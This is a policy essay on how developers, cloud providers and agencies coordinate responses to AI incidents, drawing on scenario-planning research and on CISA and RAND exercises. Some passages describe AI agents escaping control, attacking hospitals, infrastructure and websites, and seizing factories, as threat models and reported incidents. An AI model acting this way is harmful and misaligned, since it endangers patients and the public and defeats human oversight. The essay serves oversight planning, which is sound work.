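| Hour 0: a very large transfer leaves the developer's storage | Investigates and tells no outsider before it has proof | Expects the developer to call on the first day | Expects the cloud provider to call | Alerts the developer and expects it to call the authorities |
| Hour 10: the developer confirms that thieves have copied the weights | Shuts down and wipes the affected servers by hour 12 | Waits for a report | Needs the servers intact; can have a team there 24 hours after a call | Deletes detailed access logs at hour 24 unless someone asks for them |
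| Hour 30: an attack on drug pumps injures a patient in a New York hospital, and the traces point to the stolen model | Drafts a warning to hospitals and compares the traces with its model | Drafts its own warning to hospitals | Wants no warning before hour 78, so that it can watch the thieves | Plans to stop any copies of the model on its machines by hour 48 |
| Hour 44: the developer confirms the match, and the attackers are inside two more hospitals | Can give others a tool for recognising the model by hour 60 | Demands documents from the developer's security engineers by hour 60 | Asks the same engineers to help the hospitals | Waits for the recognition tool |

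The plans in the first row leave a gap. The agency counts on the cloud provider, the provider counts on the developer, and the developer wants proof, so nobody in government hears anything for at least ten hours. The parties could agree that the developer will call the agency's duty officer within two hours of any unexplained transfer large enough to contain the weights, and that the provider will call if the developer does not answer its alert. Many of these calls would be false alarms, and the agency would have to accept them without treating each one as an admission of fault.

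At hour 10, the developer's and the agency's plans conflict. Wiping the servers destroys evidence of how the thieves got in, but leaving them online might let the thieves take something else. The developer could instead disconnect the servers from the network, keep them switched on, and wipe them after the agency has copied their contents. The developer would lose a day or two of expensive computing, but that is probably worth it to learn whether the thieves still have a way in.

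The cloud provider deletes its logs at hour 24, before the agency's team can reach them. If the developer calls at hour 10, the team arrives at hour 34. Even under the new two-hour rule, it would not arrive until hour 26. The provider therefore has to change its plan and preserve the logs automatically whenever it sends a customer this kind of alert.

The hospitals might receive two warnings with different advice about the pumps, because the developer and the regulator each plan to send one. This is easy to settle, since the agency can write one warning from the developer's technical details and the regulator can leave the task to the agency. It is harder to reconcile any warning with the agency's wish for silence until hour 78. The agency might identify the thieves by watching them for two days, but patients in other hospitals would bear the risk. Participants may well still disagree about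 this after the exercise, but they can at least agree on who decides and that an injury to a patient ends the silence.

Later, the provider wants to stop copies of the model by hour 48, but the tool it needs will not exist until hour 60. The developer could prepare such a tool for every model before any theft. The developer's security engineers also have three jobs at once, since the regulator wants documents from them while the hospitals want help. The regulator could wait until hour 120 to read the documents if it orders the developer to preserve them.

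The same theft also starts four legal clocks:

| Rule | What starts the clock | Start | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer learns that thieves have the weights | Hour 10 | Hour 130 | EU AI Office |
| RAISE Act, ordinary report | The facts support a reasonable belief that the theft led to an injury | Hour 30 | Hour 102 | New York's Department of Financial Services |
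| SB 53, ordinary report | The developer discovers that the theft led to an injury | Hour 44 | Hour 404 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent notice under both state laws | The developer discovers an imminent risk to patients | Hour 44 | Hour 68 | An appropriate authority |

Lawyers could dispute some of the starting hours. If the traces at hour 30 were too weak to support a reasonable belief, New York's deadline would move to hour 116. In either case, only the urgent notice falls due within the 72 hours, so a developer that did only what the law required could make its first report almost three days after the transfer. The urgent notice also might not reach the organisations that need it. The laws leave the developer to work out which authority is appropriate, and the two state offices are allowed but not required to pass reports on to other agencies.

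The state laws make a joint notice fairly easy to design. Both require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Both also let developers amend a report later. The developer in the example could therefore send every authority the same one-page form at the same time, containing whatever it knew by then. Each state can also accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, though the developer would still have to send New York a copy at the same time.

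For the second run, the organiser might move the theft to a Saturday night and make the culprit an employee of the cloud provider. The call reaches the agency at hour 2, the servers stay on and the logs survive. But the stolen files are on machines that also hold other customers' data, and the provider's contracts forbid it from letting the agency copy that data. The first run could not have revealed this conflict, because under the original plan the developer would have wiped the machines first. The provider's lawyers would have to find a way to copy only the relevant data.

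### Committing to a response in advance

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that organisations should commit to their responses before a crisis and face consequences for breaking those commitments. Developers' published policies set out tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for releasing a model and limits on its use, and commit the companies to holding back a model that lacks the required safeguards. According to Mengesha, these policies are implicitly based on the assumption that such preventive measures will work. But even 99 per cent reliable prevention would be unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system, and in a crisis the people in charge would be having the most important conversations for the first time.

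This criticism is now partly out of date. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the RAISE Act has a similar requirement. But a developer can meet such a requirement without asking what its cloud provider or a cyber-defence agency would do. The developer in the constructed example could have complied by publishing its plan to wipe the servers.

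Mengesha also points out that developers and governments may never agree on how likely a theft or a loss of control is, and therefore on how much prevention is enough, but they can still tell one another what they would do if either happened. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of theft at one in a thousand and an official who puts it at one in ten can agree to preserve the same logs.

Other people's plans may also affect whether an organisation is willing to act. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they are unsure where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty lowering each player's expectation that the others will contribute. This resembles an assurance problem, in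 which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to do so. Knowing the others' intentions should therefore help, but the experiments only partly support this remedy, because the players were unsure about the threshold itself. Similarly, if a developer files its plans for a stolen model, the others learn what it intends to do but not how dangerous the model is.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, to make intentions visible. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and overlaps, and drills and real incidents would supply new scenarios. The registry is essentially the grid from the exercise,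 kept up to date all year. A company with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies would have reasons to resist it. Vague plans give managers room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A trigger can damage an organisation's credibility by going off too often, or let harm accumulate by going off too rarely. Somebody also has to keep maintaining the indicators. The bond might make the problem worse by giving a company that could lose money a reason to choose a trigger so extreme that it would never occur. A collection of everyone's crisis plans would also be very valuable to an attacker, so Mengesha's suggestion of restricting access to the filings seems necessary.

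Committing too early is also dangerous. If the developer in the example had posted a bond on its plan to wipe the servers by hour 12, it would have lost money for doing the right thing. Organisations should compare plans before making promises. They can firmly promise to notify one another, keep evidence and answer the phone, because these actions are useful in almost any version of the event. Whether to shut down a model that hospitals rely on depends on the facts, so it is better to agree in advance who will decide and by when. Competing interests may still give an organisation an incentive to break even a simple promise.

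### What an exercise can and cannot supply

Exercises are a good way to collect contacts. From 2027, the RAISE Act will require each large developer to give New York the names and contact details of three people who can answer inquiries. An exercise can add the phone numbers a developer needs for the agencies, the cloud provider and other developers, and participants can test them by calling on a Sunday.

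Participants can also agree on vocabulary. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably count as an "SI control incident" under the federal agencies' October list of practices, but it was not a "critical safety incident" in California. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether something is an incident and both be right. An exercise can produce a plain severity scale for people to use on the phone, however lawyers later classify the event, though it cannot change either definition. It also reveals intentions that nobody had thought to mention, such as the developer's plan to wipe its servers.

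An exercise cannot create legal authority, so practice would not have obliged OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to California. Access to evidence can also depend on the company's consent. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. An exercise could produce a better agreement about access, but a developer could still refuse to sign it.

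An exercise can't protect a company from the authorities it shares information with, either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general is suing OpenAI, which says it has engaged constructively with the office and shared information, and will continue to do so. The attorney general may have a good case, and a promise of cooperation should not put a company beyond the law. But developers' lawyers will remember the lawsuit, and a facilitator's assurance that everyone is there to learn won't bind a prosecutor.

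An exercise also can't supply missing staff or technical means. It can show that a developer's security engineers have three jobs at once at hour 44, but the company has to hire more of them. If OpenAI's training runs could not stop automatically when an agent escaped, engineers would have to build that function. And once thieves have copied a model's weights to their own machines, neither the developer nor the government can dependably recover every copy. When an exercise exposes such a weakness, the after-action report should go to a legislature, a finance director or an engineering team, because the participants can't fix it by changing their plans.

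## What have scenario studies across several agencies achieved?

The theft in the constructed example unfolds over 72 hours, whereas scenario studies concern events years ahead. Researchers have tried such studies with public bodies that were struggling to cooperate. They often report better conversations but offer much less evidence of joint action.

### Better conversations in local government

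Much of the direct research comes from the management scholars George Cairns and George Wright and their colleagues. *Enhancing foresight between multiple agencies* (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2006) compares two cases in which local government and its partner organisations were looking for grounds to collaborate on e-government, the delivery of public services online. When such work is fragmented, a council and a health service, for instance, might each pay for a system that can't read the other's records. The researchers concluded that scenarios can reduce fragmentation, because they let people discuss strategy without treating one another as adversaries and so come up with ideas that no single agency had.

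This is plausible, because an official who admits during negotiations over a shared computer system that the council's own system is failing loses bargaining power, but can say so with little risk in a story set ten years ahead. But new ideas don't necessarily lead to changed plans. Two years earlier, *Exploring e-government futures through the application of scenario planning*, by the same team (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2004), had made the stronger claim that outside facilitation changed patterns of behaviour within local government as well as mindsets. The team members were the facilitators, so they were partly judging their own work.

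Based on one of the two cases in the 2006 paper, the researchers recommended looking early and critically at the influence of the sponsor or project leader. The timing is important because a sponsor has usually set the question and chosen the participants before the first workshop. If a council had already picked a software supplier, for example, its partners might never get to write a scenario in which they all use a different one. In a doctoral thesis on participatory scenario planning, Poskitt (2018) found that how much people learned depended on whether they thought the material was relevant to their interests and the process was fair. Facilitators and the aims of the wider project strongly influenced that judgement. A developer or security agency that sponsored a study would have the same influence.

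### Agreement without action in Tasmania

*'Branching scenarios' seeking articulated action for regional regeneration* (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2017) describes the researchers' attempt to get senior people in North West Tasmania to act together. The region has lost several large factories, and its nine council areas range from about 1,500 people to more than 24,000. Councils, state agencies and federal agencies share responsibility for its economy, and its communities have a history of competing for limited funds. Because these senior people were busy and lived far apart, the researchers designed a method that took little of their time.

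The researchers began by interviewing 81 people and writing two stories about the region in 2025, one describing a very good future and the other a very bad one. They then discussed the stories with 15 officials, union leaders and heads of organisations, and separately with mayors and council chief executives at one of their regular meetings. From the transcripts, they identified ten important factors, including leadership and attitudes to education. They then ran three Delphi rounds on these factors, in which people answer the same questions repeatedly and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Participants rated each factor from 1 to 10 for its impact and for how certain that impact was, and gave a short reason.

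For the second workshop the researchers wrote "branching scenarios". To keep local leaders from blaming everything on Canberra or the world economy, they described one good and one bad future for the world and Australia, then split each into a good and a bad future for the region, depending on what local people did. The region could waste a boom or get through a slump on its own resources. Participants received the stories in advance, with questions about what they and their organisations must do in the very near future.

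Nobody answered those questions directly. The workshop produced no specific action with a named person responsible for it. More than a year later, the researchers still could not tell what action, if any, would follow.

The researchers offer several explanations. The participants had unequal power and resources, no person or organisation championed the work, and no single major action stood out as the next step. "Regeneration" may also have been too broad a goal for people with such different priorities. The researchers maintain that they involved appropriate participants, but this is hard to reconcile with what they heard in seven follow-up interviews. One mayor said that the councils could lobby for money but did not control what was spent in the region, and an economic development officer thought the right people had not yet joined the conversation. The officer was probably right, because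 people who cannot release money will have difficulty agreeing on anything that costs money.

Low attendance was another weakness. Only 13 people took part in the Delphi rounds, and only four of them answered all three. According to the paper's attendance list, only three of the 15 people at the first open session came to either session of the second workshop, so most of the people who had helped define the problem were absent when the discussion turned to action. Too few people went through the whole process to conclude that branching scenarios don't work.

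The Delphi results also show that agreement can be only apparent. Participants' scores moved closer together, and they rated adding value to the region's natural and human resources as having the highest impact. But their comments show that they meant different things by it. Some wanted large international manufacturers that could compete on price, while others wanted nearly the opposite, small quantities of high-quality goods for wealthy customers. The ground rules of the workshops allowed people to ask for clarification but not to tell anyone that an idea was wrong. This kept the discussion civil but may have made it easier to leave such differences unresolved.

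For future projects, Cairns and colleagues propose taking one clearly defined factor at a time, inviting the people with power over it, and using a Delphi survey to bring out their differences before anyone writes a scenario. This seems sensible, though they had not tested it.

It also conflicts to some degree with a principle that Cairns and Wright adopted soon afterwards. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) examined how well scenario methods suit "wicked problems", which are badly defined and involve many decision-makers with conflicting values. They follow the systems theorist C. West Churchman, who thought it morally wrong to tame one part of such a problem and leave the rest. A project that dealt only with schools in North West Tasmania might do that by training young people who then leave because there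 are no jobs. But the broad approach had produced no action, so separate narrow projects are probably the better choice, provided somebody is responsible for checking how their results affect one another.

Wright and colleagues also respond to the complaint that scenario planning is an art with little theory or rigour by listing six attributes of a good method. It should have a sound theory behind it, break a complex problem into parts without discarding any, involve everyone with a stake, challenge people's assumptions without threatening them, and lead to strategies that hold up under uncertainty. It should also produce a set of actions, with people responsible for them and a date for reporting back. The Tasmanian project did fairly well on several of these attributes but failed on the last. The researchers make only a modest claim for this popular technique, concluding that it can complement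 other structured methods for working on messy problems.

### Power and the people left out

In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright return to the Tasmanian case and argue that scenario projects neglect power. Participants may agree on a good future and on how to reach it, but more powerful people who did not take part can still stop them, either openly or by praising the plan in public and obstructing it in private. They draw on Bent Flyvbjerg's study of a Danish town-planning project over nearly two decades, from which he concluded that power largely determines whose arguments count as rational.

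Cairns and Wright also complain that scenario teams, if they consider the interests of people who are affected by a decision but have no say in it, usually treat those interests as a subject of research. They acknowledge that their own earlier "critical scenario method" had this fault, and that nobody had shown it worked in practice.

The proposed remedy, Power-Rationality Scenario Analysis, has eight stages. The participants first state the issue in as few words as possible, choose a scenario method that suits it, and place everyone who can affect the issue or be affected by it on a grid according to power and interest. A group with great power and little interest needs particular attention, because it may take an interest and resist when a plan threatens it. After writing the scenarios and devising strategies, the participants ask how each group would react to each strategy in each scenario.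 They then write plans that name the people and resources needed and include steps to win over powerful opponents, and they keep checking progress after the workshops end.

Cairns and Wright recommend that someone play the part of anyone who cannot attend. They base this on experiments by Green and Armstrong, in which students tried to predict the outcomes of real conflicts, such as a pay dispute between nurses and their employer. Students who only thought about each side's position did no better than guessing, while those who each took a role and acted out the dispute reached 90 per cent accuracy. However, the students were predicting how people would bargain. Someone playing a hospital manager may correctly guess that the manager will refuse to shut down a system, but not know whether the hospital has a backup.

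A more serious difficulty is that the remedy depends on stable relations and mutual respect among the parties, which fragmented groups often lack. Cairns and Wright admit that they have no solution to self-interest, and that a project with hidden and unresolved conflicts will most likely fail. Their method is also still only a proposal. It may be most useful before a study begins, since organisers who fill in the power grid honestly could find that they have invited the wrong people or that it is too early to start.

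### Mont Fleur

South Africa was an unpromising place for a scenario study in 1991, when it was negotiating the end of apartheid, its system of white minority rule, amid deep conflict. Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai, two professors at a university aligned with the African National Congress (ANC), wanted emerging leaders with different views to discuss the transition. They chose Shell's scenario method, and le Roux asked Adam Kahane, who ran a scenario team at Shell, to lead the meetings. Kahane recounts this in a book excerpt from his publisher, Berrett-Koehler.

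The group met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre, and asked what South Africa would be like in 2002. According to *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005) by Reos Partners, a consultancy that uses Kahane's approach, participants came from different organisations but took part in a personal capacity, and the scenarios belonged to the group, not to any institution. This let people explore an idea without committing a party to it. The group was not a balanced sample of the country, and it describes itself as slightly left of centre in the Spanish edition of its report, which Reos Partners also publishes.

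The best-known scenario is Icarus, in which a new government goes on a social spending spree that ends in a balance of payments crisis and a falling currency. Politicians on the left might have dismissed this warning from a bank, but it was probably easier to take seriously from a group that leaned their way.

The organisers then made an unusual effort to spread the results. Deeper News' *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* records that a newspaper printed the scenarios in July 1992. By Kahane's count, which Cairns and Wright quote, the team distributed 20,000 copies of the full report and held more than 100 workshops for political, business and community organisations. The effort also included newspaper inserts and televised debates. The Tasmanian researchers later thought that their own project would have benefited from some of this publicity.

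Reos Partners goes further, claiming that Mont Fleur helped to shift the ANC's economic thinking and avert an economic disaster. The ANC government did adopt a strict fiscal policy in 1996. Trevor Manuel, by then the finance minister, said in 2000 that there was "not a straight line" from Mont Fleur to that policy but that a fair amount went back to it, and that he could still recite the scenarios. This is good evidence that Manuel remembered the exercise and thought it had influenced him, but it can't establish that the ANC would otherwise have spent the country into a crisis.

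South Africa had other scenario exercises besides Mont Fleur. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes several, beginning with the "High Road" and "Low Road" that Clem Sunter's team developed at the mining company Anglo-American in the 1980s. Sunter presented his work to the ANC's leaders before the political settlement, and large financial companies sponsored further scenarios in the early 1990s. Any of these exercises could have encouraged the new government's fiscal caution, and so could the ordinary pressures of needing to borrow.

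Cairns and Wright accept that the exercise got the key decision-makers to work together but doubt its long-term benefit to most South Africans. They cite the country's decline in an international ranking of perceived corruption and its 105th place among 156 countries in a happiness ranking. These figures are weak evidence against the exercise, just as the 1996 policy is weak evidence for it. Too much else happened in South Africa over 25 years for anyone to detect the effect of a series of meetings in national averages.

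Kahane's approach became known as transformative scenario planning because its participants try to shape the future as well as prepare for it. *Transformative scenarios* (Bojer and Winter, 2024) describes projects that Reos Partners ran or supported. In Brazil, 71 education leaders gave interviews, and 41 of them met four times over 12 months. In Cyprus, equal numbers of Greek and Turkish Cypriots each gave about 15 days and met in Austria, because open discussion was too difficult on the island. Facilitators in these projects keep asking what could happen, because people asked what should happen tend to campaign for their own side, and people asked what will happen tend to compete as experts.

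Bojer and Winter report that relationships in Brazil clearly changed and that people adjusted their approaches, though they still disagreed about policy. In Cyprus, group members briefed politicians privately. Neither account includes an agreement by organisations to change their plans. The third project did lead to a formal decision. The charity Oxfam consulted more than 3,000 people, and its boards approved a new ten-year strategy in March 2020. But Oxfam's boards can adopt a strategy for the whole confederation, while Brazil and Cyprus had no similar body ready to act on what the participants had learned.

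### The quality of the evidence

Reviewers who have looked beyond individual projects are cautious. The European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios, although the limited research on impacts suggests that they can make decisions more robust and help individuals learn. Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 participatory projects carried out between 2003 and 2014, which found effects lasting more than a year in only two. Few organisers check for later effects, so the lack of evidence does not necessarily mean the projects failed. The research network Open AIR is a rare exception. It built scenarios in 2010–13, and de Beer, Elahi and Ndelle describe how it returned to them in 2024 and tried to track their results.

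Researchers found the same pattern in Mali as in Tasmania. ASSAR's brief on a Malian climate policy exercise, *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, reports that individual participants changed, but that there was limited evidence of collective transformation.

The people who assess these projects have usually also run them, so they have access and detailed knowledge but also a reason to see success, particularly if they sell the method. The Tasmanian paper deserves more trust than most because its authors reported a disappointing result of their own design. None of these projects had a comparison group of similar organisations that did not use scenarios, so we cannot tell how much people would have learned from an ordinary series of meetings. People who volunteer for a year of workshops may also already be unusually willing to cooperate.

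Some kinds of better evidence would not be very hard to collect. An organiser with 12 agencies could choose six at random to take part in the spring and leave the other six until autumn. In the summer it could send all 12 the same test request and compare how quickly the two groups passed it to the right people. This would provide some evidence of whether scenarios change the way agencies work together, though little of whether they change a country.

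### What carries over to AI

None of these studies dealt with AI, so their relevance to its oversight is a matter of judgement. The Delphi result from Tasmania seems the easiest to apply. Developers and security agencies might all rate "rapid reporting" nine out of ten, even though the developers mean a report after they have confirmed a break-in and the agencies mean a call at the first alarm. Specifying names and hours, as in the grid, would reveal the difference. Anonymous questioning could also help engineers admit how long their company needs to confirm a theft, although with only a handful of developers, a detailed answer may reveal who gave it.

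Taking part in a personal capacity would cause more problems than it did at Mont Fleur. It might let a developer's head of security speak more freely, but the company's lawyers could later disown everything. An intelligence officer who attends as a private citizen still has a duty to protect secrets. A study could begin with informal discussion, but integrating plans would need a second stage in which people with authority commit their organisations.

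Secrecy also limits the publicity that Mont Fleur depended on. A realistic scenario about stolen model weights might include details useful to a thief, and few companies would want 20,000 copies of it in circulation. The organisers could publish the general story and keep the responses confidential, but then legislators and the public would have to trust a summary, and outsiders such as hospitals would find it harder to notice that the participants had overlooked them.

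The pace of AI is also a problem for long studies. If American agencies had begun a 12-month study like Brazil's in October 2025, they would have finished just as the government was renaming several of the offices involved and setting up a task force above them. A long study is better suited to long-term decisions, such as what technical staff a regulator should have in 2030, than to reporting procedures that may change more than once during the study.

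Commercial rivalry is probably the most important difference between AI developers and the Tasmanian councils. The councils competed for public money, but they would all have gained from a richer region. A developer may gain customers when a competitor has to delay a model, so a shared picture of the future does not give it the same reason to be open about its own weaknesses.

AI oversight is an easier subject than regional regeneration in one respect. Developers and agencies can start with small steps, such as agreeing on who calls whom after a break-in, whereas the Tasmanian participants could not find an obvious next step. The people who control those steps would have to attend the whole exercise. At a developer, they probably include the executive who can stop a training run, whose time may be even harder to secure than a Tasmanian mayor's.

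## What have exercises about AI done and found?

Some of the best-known exercises about AI have taken no more than an afternoon, so executives who cannot spare several days for a scenario study might still take part. The American cyber agency CISA brought companies and security agencies together for two tabletop exercises in 2024. Since 2025, the research organisation RAND has run two-hour games in which players respond to an AI crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. AI companies also hold exercises in private, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

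Of these exercises, only CISA's are known to have produced a plan that several organisations could use afterwards. A dash in the table means that no detail is available.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Length | Scenario | Published output | Effect on plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, first | 13 June 2024 | More than 50 experts from companies and US agencies | 4 hours | Cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | Scenario and playbook | Groundwork for a joint playbook |
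| CISA, second | Later in 2024 | AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI | — | AI security incident | Scenario and playbook | Test of the draft playbook |
| RAND, rogue AI agents | 4 games from spring 2025 | 50 officials, former officials and analysts | 2 hours each | Cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Report, 2025 | Recommendations only |
| RAND, loss of control | 26 games, June 2025 to February 2026 | — | 2 hours each | Five, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control | Report | Recommendations only |
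| RAND, economy and society | 26 games, April 2025 to May 2026 | 10 to 16 per game, from government, business and civil society | 2 hours each | Mass job losses and powerful AI companies | Report, 2026 | Recommendations only |
| RAND, societal conflict | 7 games, June 2025 to April 2026 | Former officials, academics, law students, RAND staff | 2 hours each | China exploits American unrest over AI | Report, 2026 | Recommendations only |
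| Intelligence Rising | 43 games, 2020 to 2024 | — | — | Race to develop advanced AI | Paper, 2024 | Observations only |
| Company-run exercises | Reported October 2026 | Executives and teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and others | — | Public revolt after an AI catastrophe | None | Not disclosed |

### CISA's two exercises

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry, ran the first exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, the exercise had three parts, and participants discussed what an AI-related incident is, what information they would need to share, and how companies and the government could best work together.

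These basic questions were the right ones to ask in 2024. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the exercise was partly about "establishing the lexicon". Some AI companies had never worked with the agency, while the older security companies had done so for years. If a young company calls something a "model failure" and an FBI agent calls it an "intrusion", they may not realize at first that they are discussing the same event.

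CyberScoop counted 15 companies at the exercise, and CISA named 13 of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and several small firms that sell security products for AI. CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, and at most two of those three could have taken part. The U.S. government sent people from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice Departments and the office of the director of national intelligence. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

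Developers and security agencies therefore worked through the same events, but the list includes no body whose main job is to regulate companies, such as the Federal Trade Commission. The absence of such regulators may have made it easier for the companies to talk. They still had to be a little careful, since the FBI and the Justice Department can investigate and prosecute a company as well as help it.

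CISA published a press release the next day, with statements from ten of the companies. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, called security "a team sport", and others praised practice and partnership. None of the companies mentioned a gap that the exercise had exposed. That is normal for a press release, but it gives outsiders little to judge the exercise by.

*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second exercise, which is more interesting because CISA used it to test a draft of its playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. An operator can spot problems that a developer would miss. For example, a developer might ask for the AI system's records from the past week, and a water company might reply that its system overwrites them every night. CISA also published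 the scenarios so that other organisations can use them.

The finished document, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, appeared in January 2025. It asks AI companies and the organisations that use their systems to report incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA voluntarily, lists the details a useful report should contain, and describes what the agency may do with the information.

The playbook gives companies and agencies a common procedure, which they did not have before. But it is CISA's document, and a company's own incident plan might still require several lawyers to approve every notice. CISA's account of the exercises includes no example of a company rewriting its plan to fit the playbook.

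OpenAI took part in the first exercise, and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre observed it. In the Medicare break-in two years later, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia instead of calling the Directorate, which suggests that the exercise's benefits may have been limited.

It would be unfair to judge CISA's work by this case. Its exercises did aim to explore information sharing with international participants as well as the US government, but people who meet once may well have changed jobs two years later. The scenario also dealt with a different danger. Romans spoke of incidents that threaten an AI system or another system that an AI has created, whereas the Medicare portal was an ordinary government website that an AI agent attacked. The organisers in 2024 were mainly thinking about attacks on AI, but in the most publicised incidents of 2026, AI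 was the intruder.

CISA's later work on AI incidents has taken other forms, such as the vulnerability clearinghouse and its October 2026 advice that companies hold drills. Drills are useful, but a company that drills alone won't discover, for example, that CISA expects a call six hours earlier than the company plans to make it.

### How RAND's games work

RAND's Infinite Potential series consists of games about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some researchers define AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, but definitions vary and RAND does not insist on one. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations so far in the hundreds. The published sets cannot simply be added up, because the same scenario, Business and Civil Society, appears in both sets of 26 games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games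 with European settings or players, which may also overlap with the others.

The researchers think governments will probably make most of their AI policy in response to crises rather than in advance, so they want to know what officials would wish they had prepared.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game in detail. The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Participants don't need to prepare. An expert tells the players that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players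 discuss the government's goals and recommend a course of action to the president.

A week then passes in the story. A second briefing confirms that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have since spread around the world, and are taking control of factories. The players reconsider their first decisions and make new ones. In some games they also discuss what earlier action could have prevented the crisis. Throughout the game, a notetaker records the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted, and the playbooks they thought someone should write.

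RAND set the scenario only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that politics and technology would otherwise be largely unchanged. This was sensible, because players imagining 2040 can easily assume that someone has already solved the problem.

The four groups had very different mixes of analysts and officials. According to the report's table, the first had 12 analysts and two current or former officials, while the fourth had 11 current or former officials and no analysts. Overall, there were 17 officials and 33 analysts. The officials came from defence, diplomacy, finance, commerce and intelligence, and some had been deputy secretaries. The table has no category for people from AI companies.

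### What the players asked for

In these four games, the players' advice depended mostly on who they thought was behind the attack. If they thought it was China, they would treat it as an act of war and try to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as one against Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they would want China in an international coalition. If they thought it was a rogue AI agent, they would need China's cooperation very quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

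The question of who was responsible soon arose in a real but much smaller case, when Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. The 2025 players had also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. This would have been useful in July 2026, when a company's safety evaluation produced activity that must have looked like organised crime to outsiders.

Players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would be useful regardless of who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Participants in a joint exercise could safely promise in advance to take these steps, as they could with preserving evidence.

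All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. That list names broad sectors such as energy and water, which is not much help to someone who has to decide within an hour which pumping station to disconnect. The players recognised that they would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including some abroad. In two games they also discussed how putting shutdown switches in so many products would affect security and civil rights.

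Reports on the other sets of games also recommend that the government get better information about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that the government learn to evaluate advanced models itself so that it does not have to rely on what developers report. Players in those games worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* calls for more government visibility into AI development, supply chains and infrastructure. Players in those games faced a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger over lost jobs and AI safety, and then physical attacks on AI facilities.

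Unclear authority was another recurring problem. In the societal conflict games, state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved. RAND recommends deciding in advance who will lead the response to a campaign that crosses several jurisdictions. Services Australia was in a similar position to those state and local officials when it received OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in.

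Players in every set of games wanted playbooks, but for very different purposes. In the economic games, they wanted one for dealing with dominant AI companies, with steps ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention. RAND also recommends that legislators authorise emergency spending in advance, to begin automatically when job losses pass a threshold. This is one of the more practical suggestions in the series, because it specifies both a trigger and an action, and legislators would not have to reach agreement during the crisis. Choosing the threshold would be difficult, because unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions and economists might argue for months over how much of it AI had caused.

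In another game, the development of AGI sets off the crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Two officials could therefore disagree about an emergency measure without realizing that they define AGI differently. A facilitator could reveal such differences in five minutes by asking everyone to write down a definition before the discussion starts.

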